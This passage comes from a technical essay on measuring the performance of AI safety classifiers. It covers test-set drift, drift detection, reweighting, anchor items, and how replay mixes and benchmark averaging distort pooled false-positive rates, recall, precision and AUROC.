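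Not all of the improvement is due to drift. The study selected threats that the classifier had missed, which partly explains the low scores before the update. Customers may also have been sending gambling requests all along, in which case the original training data had a gap and the traffic hadn't changed. The category of false territorial claims depends on the rules in Sangfor's market. Meta's Llama-Guard-3 scored 0.9 out of 100 on it, probably in part because its own policy doesn't prohibit such claims. Sangfor produced all these figures itself, although it has published the test sets.

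Still, Sangfor's 15 threats in about two months average roughly one every four days. Even if only some of them had never been seen anywhere before, a test set from March would have lacked examples of threats that mattered to customers by June.

### Changes within one ChatGPT deployment

The best evidence of how quickly a dataset of ordinary traffic falls out of date comes from OpenAI's replay of logged conversations. Williams and colleagues compared how much misbehaviour rates varied within one model's deployment with how much they changed from one model to the next, measuring both as ratios and excluding weeks with few samples. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent deployments. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between deployments were larger, so the biggest changes tended to come with a new model.

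Changes in what users sent can't explain all the variation within a deployment, because OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments while the models were in use. Chance probably also contributed. If a behaviour occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, a weekly sample of 50,000 would contain five cases on average, and most weeks would have two to nine.

The prefix error in the same study is a cleaner measure because only the conversations differ. It was at most a factor of about 2.5. An operator could tolerate that error when estimating how many conversations a classifier will flag, but not when checking whether a false-positive rate has risen from 0.05% to 0.1%.

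### Detecting drift without labels

An operator wants to know that a test set is out of date before a serious failure occurs. The flag rate is a poor indicator of missed violations, so Sandoval and Topcu instead monitor the error estimates that their method derives from the classifier's internal activations.

To test this, they used recorded examples from WildGuardMix as normal traffic for Llama-Guard-3. After 2,000 normal examples, they began to mix in examples from a category of harm that their estimator hadn't been trained on. That category's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000 examples. They did this ten times for each of ten categories.

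The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs. The new category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic when it did so, and by that point about 420 of the injected examples had arrived. The monitor also raised a false alarm in 14 of 90 runs on normal traffic. A simpler method, which compares the distribution of the classifier's current scores with that of its earlier ones, also detected all 100 campaigns. It was slightly slower, detecting them at a median of 13.4% of traffic, but raised no false alarms.

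After an alarm, the system labelled up to four batches of 300 examples and used them to update the estimator. This met the team's standard in 79 of 100 cases and took a median of 600 labels, including those for the final check. The standard was lenient because it allowed recall to be up to 5 points below its original level. Recall on held-out examples rose in only 44 of the 79 cases that met the standard.

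The main limitation is that the team injected the drift into recorded traffic. Each campaign involved one category, started at a known point and grew at a fixed rate. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that they haven't tested drift as it arises in a live deployment. The campaigns were also large. A real one might raise prevalence from 0.1% to 0.2%, a far smaller change than those that set off the alarm here.

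Sangfor uses a different signal to look for unfamiliar topics. Its software represents each conversation as a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and calculates the average distance to the ten most similar training examples:

novelty of x = (1/10) × Σ (1 − cosine similarity between x and neighbour i)

Conversations more distant than 99% of the training data count as novel. When at least 30 of them form a cluster, people review it and decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change or noise. This can find harmful requests that are phrased normally. AdaptiveGuard, an earlier system that looks for unusual prompts, never flagged the false territorial claims or the physical-harm misinformation. However, people don't review a cluster until it has 30 conversations, so a rare and serious attack could go unnoticed.

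### What reweighting can repair

Some drift doesn't require new examples. If only prevalence has changed, an evaluator can correct precision by giving each stored example a weight:

weight = share of its label in live traffic / share of its label in the stored set

If half of a stored set is harmful and live prevalence is 0.1%, each harmful example gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, and each harmless one gets a weight of 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998. Computing precision with these weights gives the same result as using the live prevalence in the formula for precision. An evaluator can also weight request types by their share of current traffic if the set contains examples of each type.

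Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the limits of reweighting in *Available Guardrails*, using a selective predictor, a system that acts only when its prediction seems reliable enough. Its precision is the share of its actions that are correct, and its coverage is the share of requests on which it acts. They set a precision target of 90%. The experiments used CLINC, a dataset for identifying what users want from a virtual assistant, so they concern drift in general rather than safety traffic.

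Some CLINC requests are out of scope, meaning they match none of the assistant's functions. When the team raised the share of these requests to 30%, precision under the old settings was 0.753. Reweighting with the true shares restored it to 0.935, but the system then acted on only 45.5% of requests. With estimated weights, the system acted on 68.7% of requests, but precision was 0.867, below the target. An operator of a safety classifier would usually have to estimate the weights too, because it doesn't know the true prevalence of violations.

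Priye and colleagues then kept the requests the same but changed which outcomes were correct, so that some of the system's confident, correct answers became errors. Reweighting compares new requests with old ones, so it had nothing to correct. At 5% severity, new labels brought precision back to 0.913 but roughly halved coverage. At 10%, the system could no longer demonstrate adequate precision and stopped acting. The team also tested a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic. It detected a change of 2.5% within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

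A new safety policy is a change of this second type. If an operator bans betting advice, users' requests may not change at all, but the only remedy is to relabel the stored examples. Reweighting can't deal with a new jailbreak either, because the old dataset contains no examples of it.

### What a frozen set is still good for

A set that never changes has one advantage over fresh traffic, which is that it can separate a change in the classifier from a change in what users send. Suppose an operator replaces its classifier between spring and autumn and collects new attacks in each season. Recall might look like this:

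| | Spring attacks | Autumn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 90% | 78% |
| New classifier | 92% | 84% |

The full table shows that harder attacks lowered the old classifier's recall by 12 points and that replacing it recovered 6 of them. On the frozen spring set, the new classifier's recall is 2 points higher than the old one's. An operator that tested each classifier only on attacks from its own season would see recall fall from 90% to 84% and might conclude that the replacement was a mistake.

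Results on the frozen set don't show that recall is now 84%, and they understate how much the new classifier helps against current attacks. Although they are good evidence that a classifier has improved on known attacks, they don't reliably indicate how many attacks it catches today.

### Refresh schedules

Piet and colleagues compared several schedules for retraining their detector. In one experiment they started with a single week of labelled data. They then retrained either with correct labels or with labels that the detector had assigned itself. The table gives recall over the whole period at a false-positive rate of 0.3%:

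| Retraining | Correct labels | Detector's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| Monthly | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Every two months | 99.6% | 95.5% |
| Never | 95.5% | 95.5% |

How often the detector was retrained made almost no difference when the labels were correct. When it was retrained on its own labels, weekly updates improved it but less frequent ones hardly helped. Starting with a full month of labelled data mostly fixed this. Weekly and monthly retraining on the detector's own labels then both reached a recall of 99.7% in the last month, even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

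These training schedules are also relevant to test sets, because they imply that jailbreaks from one or two months earlier were still similar enough to current ones to train a detector to catch them. If the unchanged detector's recall fell steadily, it lost about 0.6 points a month. At that rate, an evaluator would have needed new attacks about every seven weeks to keep a replay result within 1 point of current recall. This estimate is only a starting point, since it comes from one detector and the jailbreaks of 2023.

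The success of self-labelling doesn't carry over to evaluation. If a classifier labels its own new test examples, its predictions will match every label and it will appear to have perfect recall. Refreshing the test set requires labels from people or from a judge that makes different mistakes.

A fixed schedule is also too slow for sudden changes. Sangfor updates its classifier whenever its team confirms a new threat, which takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. An operator could likewise add held-out examples of each new threat to its test set as soon as someone confirms it. But a set that grows only in this way consists increasingly of the classifier's past failures, so it can't be used to estimate recall on typical attacks. The operator still needs a regular random sample of recent traffic, especially to measure false positives.

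Researchers have also proposed benchmarks that evaluators can renew. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for safety tests. But scores on each new version aren't directly comparable with scores on the old one.

### Anchor items

Anchor items are examples that stay in the set through every refresh so evaluators can compare results across versions. An evaluator might replace 1,600 of 2,000 attacks each quarter and keep the other 400. If a new classifier's recall is lower on the new attacks but unchanged on the anchors, the attacks have probably become harder. If recall has fallen on the anchors too, the new classifier is worse than the old one at detecting those older attacks. The evaluator can make this paired comparison even after the old classifier is no longer available, because its decisions on the anchors are on file.

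Anchors should be a random sample of the old set, since a selection of easy or famous attacks would show too little change. Evaluators have to replace some anchors over time, because developers may train on them or every classifier may eventually catch them all. A different group of anchors then connects each version to the next, and the errors accumulate. If each connection has a standard error of 1 point and the errors are independent, a comparison across nine connections has a standard error of 3 points.

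Sangfor's process includes a check that works much like a set of anchors. A new version goes into production only if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has dropped by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Because each version is compared only with the one immediately before it, a classifier could lose 4 points on an old threat in each of five updates, pass every check and end up 20 points worse. In the study, though, F1 didn't drop by even 1 point on any threat between that threat's own update and the final version. Comparing each version with the best earlier score would prevent small losses from adding up in this way.

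Sandoval and Topcu ran into a related problem in some experiments where they injected several categories of harm one after another. After each repair, they updated their monitor's reference for normal traffic to include the latest category. Two of the five sequences ended when a new category raised no alarm. In one of them, more than half of what the monitor treated as normal was attack material. A fixed sample of the original traffic, kept alongside the updated reference, would have shown how far the reference had drifted from it.

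When the policy changes, the anchors also need new labels. Evaluators should keep the old labels and score the classifier against both sets, because otherwise a new rule will look like a sudden decline in the classifier's performance.

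## How unequal replay rates across sources distort combined metrics

Even with current examples and reliable labels, an evaluator who replays several sources has to decide how often to send each one, and that choice affects every metric pooled across them. If a script sends more technical questions and fewer everyday chats, the pooled false-positive rate can rise more than tenfold, even though the classifier makes the same decision on every example.

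The mix of sources is often accidental. If a script replays every source at ten events a minute, a set of 1,000 prompts influences the combined metric as much as a log of a million conversations. If the script instead replays everything once, the log has 1,000 times as much influence. The mix also shifts when an engineer adds a dataset, or when long conversations time out more often than short ones.

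### The error in a pooled false-positive rate

Let w be a source's share of the harmless replay events and q its share of harmless live traffic. The pooled false-positive rate adds up the contributions of all the sources:

pooled FPR = Σ w × FPR

If each source represents its part of live traffic well, the live rate is Σ q × FPR. Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

error = Σ (w − q) × FPR

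With only two sources, the error simplifies to (w₂ − q₂) × (FPR₂ − FPR₁), or how much the script over-represents the second source times how much higher its false-positive rate is than that of the first. The error is zero if the replay shares match the traffic shares, or if the classifier has the same false-positive rate on every source. With three or more sources, errors in opposite directions can also cancel by chance, but changing the script can undo this.

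Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of everyday chats and 5% of technical questions, and that 98% of harmless live requests are everyday chats:

| Everyday chats : technical questions | Pooled false-positive rate | False alarms per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 98:2 (live traffic) | 0.198% | 1,980 |
| 90:10 | 0.59% | 5,900 |
| 50:50 | 2.55% | 25,500 |

An operator with a limit of 0.5% would reject this classifier after either of the last two runs, though it would easily meet the limit on live traffic.

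*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open classifier for 46 languages besides English, makes a similar distinction between two kinds of false alarm. A "boundary" false positive is a harmless prompt close to a policy line, such as a question about chemical safety. A "baseline" false positive is an ordinary prompt that doesn't resemble anything forbidden. The two need different training data, so the target mix for the English version is 40% boundary prompts, 30% ordinary harmless prompts and 30% harmful ones, which makes boundary prompts 57% of the harmless examples. That may be sensible for training, but if an evaluator replayed technical questions and everyday chats in the same proportions, the pooled rate in the example would be 2.9%, nearly 15 times the live rate.

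Matching the traffic shares does not help if a source represents its part of traffic badly. If FPR* is the classifier's rate on the live requests that a source stands for, the full error is

error = Σ (w − q) × FPR + Σ q × (FPR − FPR*)

The second sum remains even when w equals q. For example, if the technical questions that users send have a false-positive rate of 3%, the stored set overstates the overall rate by 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 percentage points. Some live requests may also resemble none of the sources. If these requests make up 5% of traffic, they could add up to 5 percentage points to the live rate, and no choice of replay rates would reveal it.

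### A better classifier with a worse score

Suppose engineers build a new classifier that wrongly flags 0.05% of everyday chats and 4% of technical questions, and both rates are lower than the old classifier's. The old classifier's last run used a 90:10 mix, but someone has since changed the script to send both sources equally often.

| | Everyday chats | Technical questions | 90:10 | 50:50 | 98:2 (live) |
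|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 0.1% | 5% | 0.59% | 2.55% | 0.198% |
| New classifier | 0.05% | 4% | 0.45% | 2.03% | 0.129% |

The evaluator compares the new classifier's 2.03% with the old one's 0.59% and concludes that false alarms have more than tripled. On live traffic they would fall by about a third. This is Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups in different proportions reverses a difference that holds within every group. A significance test on the pooled figures would not reveal the error, because with 20,000 events in each run, z would be about 13 in favour of the worse classifier.

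Running both classifiers on the same mix prevents the paradox, because a classifier that is better on every source is then better overall. But the ranking can still depend on the mix when each classifier is better on a different source. For example, a third classifier might wrongly flag 0.2% of everyday chats and 2% of technical questions. At a 50:50 mix, its overall rate is 1.1%, compared with the old classifier's 2.55%. At 98:2, its rate is 0.236%, which is worse than the old classifier's 0.198%. The two rates are equal when technical questions make up about 3.2% of harmless traffic, so the evaluator needs to know whether their share of live traffic is above or below that figure.

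### Recall depends on the mix of attacks

For recall, w is a source's share of the violating events, so a mixed dataset may count heavily towards recall and hardly at all towards the false-positive rate, or the reverse.

Suppose a classifier catches 98% of direct requests for harmful content and 60% of disguised ones. If the replay script sends ten direct requests for each disguised one, combined recall is (10 × 98% + 60%) / 11 = 94.5%. If it sends equal numbers, combined recall is 79%.

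The right mix is harder to find for attacks than for harmless requests, because the operator doesn't know about the attacks that get through. If users send equal numbers of direct and disguised attacks, the classifier catches 98 direct attacks for every 60 disguised ones. An operator who counted only the flagged attacks would conclude that 38% of attacks were disguised and estimate recall at 84%. Dividing each count by its recall (98 / 0.98 and 60 / 0.60) recovers the equal shares, if recall measured on stored attacks still holds on live ones.

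Sangfor's original classifier, which missed most harmful gambling requests but flagged two-thirds of harmless role-play prompts, gives an idea of how large the effect can be. Its false-positive rate on gambling, according to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, was only 17.8%. Pooling the two test sets in different proportions would give these results:

| Gambling : role-play | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
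|---|---|---|
| 9:1 | 48.1% | 22.7% |
| 1:1 | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| 1:9 | 91.9% | 62.0% |

Depending on the mix, an evaluator could report that this classifier catches half of all attacks or nine in ten. After Sangfor retrained it for each threat, its true-positive rates were 98.9% on gambling and 97.7% on role-play, and its false-positive rates were 1.5% and 1.7%, so the mix would hardly matter. The distortion is largest for classifiers with uneven performance, which are also the ones whose weak points an evaluator most needs to find.

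### Replayed attacks on a live dashboard

Some operators may also want to send stored attacks through the production system to check that its classifier still works. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter in its guide to running reliable online services, suggests artificial traffic for services with few users. At ten requests an hour, a single failure produces an hourly error rate of 10%, so real requests alone are a poor basis for alerts. But Google warns that successful artificial requests can hide a fault that affects only real users.

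The same thing can happen to a flag rate. Suppose a classifier handles 100,000 live requests a day and flags 50 of them. The operator also sends 1,000 stored attacks, of which the classifier flags 950. If the dashboard counts everything together, it shows 1,000 flags in 101,000 events:

| | Live flags | Replay flags | Flag rate on the dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 50 of 100,000 | 950 of 1,000 | 0.99% |
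| Half as much replay | 50 of 100,000 | 475 of 500 | 0.52% |
| Live flags double | 100 of 100,000 | 950 of 1,000 | 1.04% |
| Classifier stops flagging live requests | 0 of 100,000 | 950 of 1,000 | 0.94% |

A harmless change to the replay schedule nearly halves the rate on the dashboard. Doubling the number of flagged users changes it by only 0.05 percentage points, as does a complete failure on live traffic. An alert for changes of more than 0.1 points would go off for the schedule change in the second row but miss the two problems in the rows below.

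Mixing in replay also inflates precision. If 10 of the 50 live flags are correct, live precision is 20%. Including the 950 flagged replayed attacks raises precision to 96%.

The operator can avoid these distortions by tagging every replayed event and charting the two streams separately. The tag should be in the event's metadata, because it might influence the classifier if it were in the text. Any other process that learns from traffic also needs to exclude tagged events. Suppose an operator sets the threshold so that the classifier flags 0.1% of requests. With 101,000 events, that allows 101 flags. If the stored attacks have the highest scores, they use up all 101, and the classifier flags no live requests and only a tenth of the attacks.

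Separate charts are also useful for small products. Google notes that when a team monitors several small services as one, a service may fail completely without registering as a significant event. If a product receives 1% of an operator's traffic and has a typical flag rate, losing all its flags would lower the combined flag rate by only 1% of its value.

### Repeated items

Because repeated passes add no new examples, a high replay rate can also make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose a script sends 500 harmless prompts 20 times each, and a deterministic classifier wrongly flags 25 of them. The log then contains 10,000 events and 500 flags but only 500 independent observations. The false-positive rate is 5% either way. Its 95% margin of error is not:

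- with 500 observations, 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 500) = 1.9 percentage points
- with 10,000 observations, 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000) = 0.43 percentage points

The second margin is too narrow by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. An evaluator who used it might report a difference between two classifiers that chance could easily produce.

If the classifier or the protected model is partly random, repeats add some information, and the correction for reworded attacks applies here too. If each prompt is sent 20 times and the results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 events are equivalent to about 950 independent ones.

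Uneven repetition is worse. If a script sends 50 of the 500 prompts 100 times each and the other 450 once, those 50 account for 92% of the events. The flag rate averaged over events is then about as precise as one from a test on 59 prompts. This effective sample size is (Σ r)² / Σ r², where r is the number of times the script sent each prompt. The evaluator can recover most of the lost precision by calculating a flag rate for each prompt and then averaging over the 500 prompts.

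Near-copies need similar treatment. *HaloGuard 1.0* groups each prompt with its harmless counterpart, disguised versions and translations, and puts the whole group in either the training or the test data. Evaluators can estimate uncertainty by resampling such groups instead of single events. The same prompt may also appear in two public datasets under different names, so evaluators should search for duplicates across sources before counting observations.

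### Weighting events by their chance of being sent

Unequal replay rates do no harm if the evaluator records them and corrects for them. Inverse-probability weighting does this for examples drawn from a log. If the script had a probability s of sending an example, the evaluator gives that example a weight of 1/s:

estimated FPR = Σ (flag / s) / Σ (1 / s)

where flag is 1 if the classifier flagged the example and 0 if it didn't, and both sums run over the harmless examples sent.

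Take a log with 980,000 everyday chats and 20,000 technical questions, all harmless. The evaluator replays 10,000 of each. An everyday chat had a 1 in 98 chance of selection and a technical question a 1 in 2 chance, so the weights are 98 and 2:

| | Sent | Flagged | Weight | Weighted flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chats | 10,000 | 10 | 98 | 980 |
| Technical questions | 10,000 | 500 | 2 | 1,000 |

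The weighted total is 1,980 flags in a million conversations, or 0.198%, which is the live rate. Without weights, the result would be 510 flags in 20,000, or 2.55%.

To calculate the uncertainty, the evaluator treats each source as a separate sample:

variance = Σ q² × FPR × (1 − FPR) / n

where n is the number of different examples from the source. This gives a margin of ±0.061 percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from the everyday chats, because the estimate depends on only ten flags among them. A sample in the live proportions, with 19,600 chats and 400 technical questions, would have had the same margin. The best split would be about seven chats to one technical question, with a margin of ±0.049 points. An evaluator can therefore choose replay rates for statistical precision, or to test a weak area thoroughly, and leave the weights to restore the live mix.

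The method has several limits:

- It can't correct for a source that the script never sends, since no weight makes up for missing examples.
- A very low sending probability makes the result fragile. If the script sends 100 of a million conversations, each one stands for 10,000, and a single flag moves the estimate by a full percentage point.
- The log has to record which events the classifier processed as well as which ones the script tried to send. If long conversations time out half the time, their true probability is half the intended one.
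- Public datasets and handwritten attacks don't come from the operator's traffic, so they have no sending probability to invert. The evaluator can use q / w as the weight instead, but then needs an estimate of q.

To estimate q, an operator can sort a random sample of live requests by source. If 2% of 2,000 requests are technical, the margin of error is about ±0.6 points, which puts the classifier's live false-positive rate between 0.17% and 0.23%. Sorting errors may matter more than sampling error. If the person or model sorting the requests mislabels 1% of everyday chats as technical questions, the technical share appears to be nearly 3%, and the estimated false-positive rate rises to about 0.25%.

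### Source by source, equal weights or traffic weights

The simplest remedy is to report each source separately, with its number of distinct examples. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* does this for 15 test sets, with no overall average. Separate results also show differences that a pooled figure hides, such as the uneven gaps in Fomin's tests on unfamiliar datasets. But they are noisy when the sources are small. With 200 harmless examples, a classifier with a true false-positive rate of 5% could easily have a measured rate from 2% to 8%, so among 20 such sources a few will look unusually good or bad by chance. Someone choosing one classifier will also probably combine the results anyway.

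An equal-weight average gives every source the same influence, regardless of how many examples it has or how often the script sends them. It is easy to reproduce and stays the same when replay rates change, but it depends on how the evaluator divides the examples into sources. In the first example, the equal-weight average is 2.55%. If the evaluator splits the technical questions into chemistry and computer security, each with a rate of 5%, the average becomes 3.37%, even though the classifier and the examples are the same.

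A traffic-weighted average estimates how often users will encounter a false alarm, so it is better for predicting the effect of a launch. But it gives almost no weight to rare groups. If questions from emergency doctors make up 0.01% of traffic and the classifier blocks all of them, the average rises by only 0.01 percentage points. An operator that cares about such a group needs a separate limit on that group's false alarm rate.

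When the traffic shares are uncertain, the evaluator can calculate the combined rate for a range of plausible shares. If technical questions make up 1% to 4% of harmless traffic, the old classifier's false-positive rate is between 0.15% and 0.30%. If disguised requests make up 10% to 70% of attacks, recall in the earlier example is between 71% and 94%. Even if the shares are unknown, the combined rate lies between the lowest and highest rates for any single source.

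The range also shows whether a comparison depends on the mix. The new classifier is better on both sources, so it does better overall whatever the traffic shares are. The third classifier, which is better only on technical questions, does worse than the old one when they make up 1% of traffic (0.218% against 0.149%) and better when they make up 4% (0.272% against 0.296%). With that much uncertainty, the evaluator should report that the choice is open until someone measures the share more accurately.

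### Precision and AUROC need separate care

Averaging precision over sources gives the wrong answer even with correct traffic shares. Suppose the old classifier catches 90% of violations from both sources, and that the live traffic also contains 1,000 violations, most of them among the technical questions:

| | Harmless requests | False alarms | Violations | Caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
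| Everyday chats | 980,000 | 980 | 100 | 90 | 8.4% |
| Technical questions | 20,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 810 | 44.8% |
| Together | 1,000,000 | 1,980 | 1,000 | 900 | 31.3% |

The equal-weight average of the two precisions is 26.6%. The traffic-weighted average is about 9%. Neither is close to the true 31.3%, because precision is a share of flags, and technical questions produce 63% of the flags from 2% of the traffic. The evaluator has to estimate the true positives and the false positives separately and divide at the end:

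precision = π × Σ (a × TPR) / [π × Σ (a × TPR) + (1 − π) × Σ (q × FPR)]

where π is the overall prevalence and a is each source's share of live violations. This requires two sets of shares, and a is usually the harder to estimate. The F1 score has the same problem, since it is calculated partly from precision.

AUROC is harder to combine because it compares pairs of examples, and the two examples in a pair can come from different sources. The pooled value is

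pooled AUROC = Σ Σ aᵢ × qⱼ × AUROCᵢⱼ

where aᵢ is source i's share of the violating examples in the pool, qⱼ is source j's share of the harmless ones, and AUROCᵢⱼ is the AUROC for violating examples from source i against harmless ones from source j.

A classifier can rank perfectly within each source and still have a mediocre pooled AUROC. Suppose harmless chats score 0.1 and harmful chats 0.5, while harmless technical questions score 0.6 and harmful ones 0.9. The AUROC within each source is 1, but harmful chats score below harmless technical questions. If each source supplies half of the harmful examples and half of the harmless ones, a quarter of all harmful-harmless pairs are ranked wrongly, and the pooled AUROC is 0.75. If only 2% of the harmless examples are technical, as in live traffic, and the harmful examples are still evenly split, the pooled AUROC is 0.99.

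Pooling datasets can also make a classifier look better than it is. Suppose two datasets are the same size, and 90% of the examples in the first are harmful but only 10% in the second. A classifier that gives every example in the first dataset the same high score and every example in the second the same low score has a pooled AUROC of 0.90, even though its AUROC within each dataset is 0.5, no better than chance.

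Evaluators can detect both problems by calculating AUROC within each source that has examples of both classes. The pooled figure is still relevant if the operator uses one threshold for all requests, because scores from different sources then have to be comparable, but the evaluator should weight the pairs by their sources' shares of live traffic. An operator that can reliably identify technical questions could set a separate threshold for them, and the results within each source would then matter more.

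### How guardrail papers average their benchmarks

Papers on safety classifiers usually combine results from several public benchmarks into one score, but they weight the benchmarks differently. *WildGuard* (2024) weights five public benchmarks equally and reports results on its own test set separately. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao et al., 2025) weights each benchmark's F1 by its number of examples, because the benchmarks range from about 100 examples to 3,000. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu et al., 2026) and *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) adopt this weighting. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports "macro-averaged" F1 and cites WildGuard's protocol. That term normally means equal weights, but the average can be over benchmarks or over the harmful and harmless classes.

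Weighting by the number of examples is equivalent to replaying every example once. The weights then depend on how many prompts each benchmark's makers happened to collect. In *REALGUARD*'s test of harmful requests, ToxicChat has 2,853 of the 6,956 examples and therefore 41% of the weight. HarmBench has 239 and gets 3.4%. With equal weights, each of the six benchmarks would count for 16.7%. The table compares the published averages with recalculated ones:

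| Classifier | ToxicChat F1 | HarmBench F1 | Weighted by examples (published) | Equal weights (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose setting | 82.7 | 98.5 | 83.7 | 87.1 |
| REALGUARD-8B | 81.2 | 92.5 | 82.8 | 87.8 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 78.6 | 91.6 | 81.0 | 86.9 |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 79.9 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 84.5 |
| WildGuard | 70.7 | 99.4 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict setting | 68.5 | 100.0 | 76.5 | 86.3 |
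| Llama Guard 3-8B | 54.0 | 98.9 | 68.8 | 80.0 |

Roblox Guard leads WildGuard by 2.0 points in the published column but trails it by 2.2 with equal weights. Roblox Guard's advantage comes from ToxicChat, while WildGuard's comes mainly from HarmBench. All 239 HarmBench prompts are harmful, so the F1 scores imply that WildGuard caught 236 of them and Roblox Guard only 160. The top two classifiers also swap places, but by less than a point, which is too little to mean much. REALGUARD-8B's HarmBench score alone had a standard deviation of 4.1 points across the three training runs behind its results.

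Weighting the benchmarks equally isn't necessarily fairer. Two of the six, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, contain no harmless prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score on both. Together they have 5% of the weight in the published average but a third with equal weights. This helps explain why Qwen3Guard's strict setting, which flags more requests, is 7.3 points behind the loose setting in the published average but only 0.8 behind with equal weights.

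The choice of weights affects other published comparisons too. In *GuardReasoner*'s results for harmful requests, its largest model leads WildGuard by 3.1 points, but equal weights reduce the lead to 0.3. Wang and colleagues' larger model leads the same GuardReasoner model by 0.8 points in their published average for prompts, and equal weights increase the lead to 1.4. There is no sign that sample weights consistently favour newer systems.

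*REALGUARD* then averages again, over three tasks: judging requests, judging replies and recognising refusals. The WildGuard test set appears in all three and supplies 79% of the examples for refusals. After both rounds of averaging, it has about 42% of the weight in the headline score, although it contributes only 13% of the distinct examples. ToxicChat has the most influence on the request score but only about 14% of the weight in the headline score.

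None of these averages predicts how a classifier would do on a particular operator's traffic. The papers publish F1 for every benchmark, so readers can try other weights, as in the table. But F1 depends partly on precision, which varies with the benchmark's prevalence, so an operator can't estimate F1 on its own traffic by weighting these scores by its traffic shares. It would need the true-positive and false-positive rates for each benchmark. *REALGUARD* reports recall and accuracy only for whole tasks, after combining the benchmarks.
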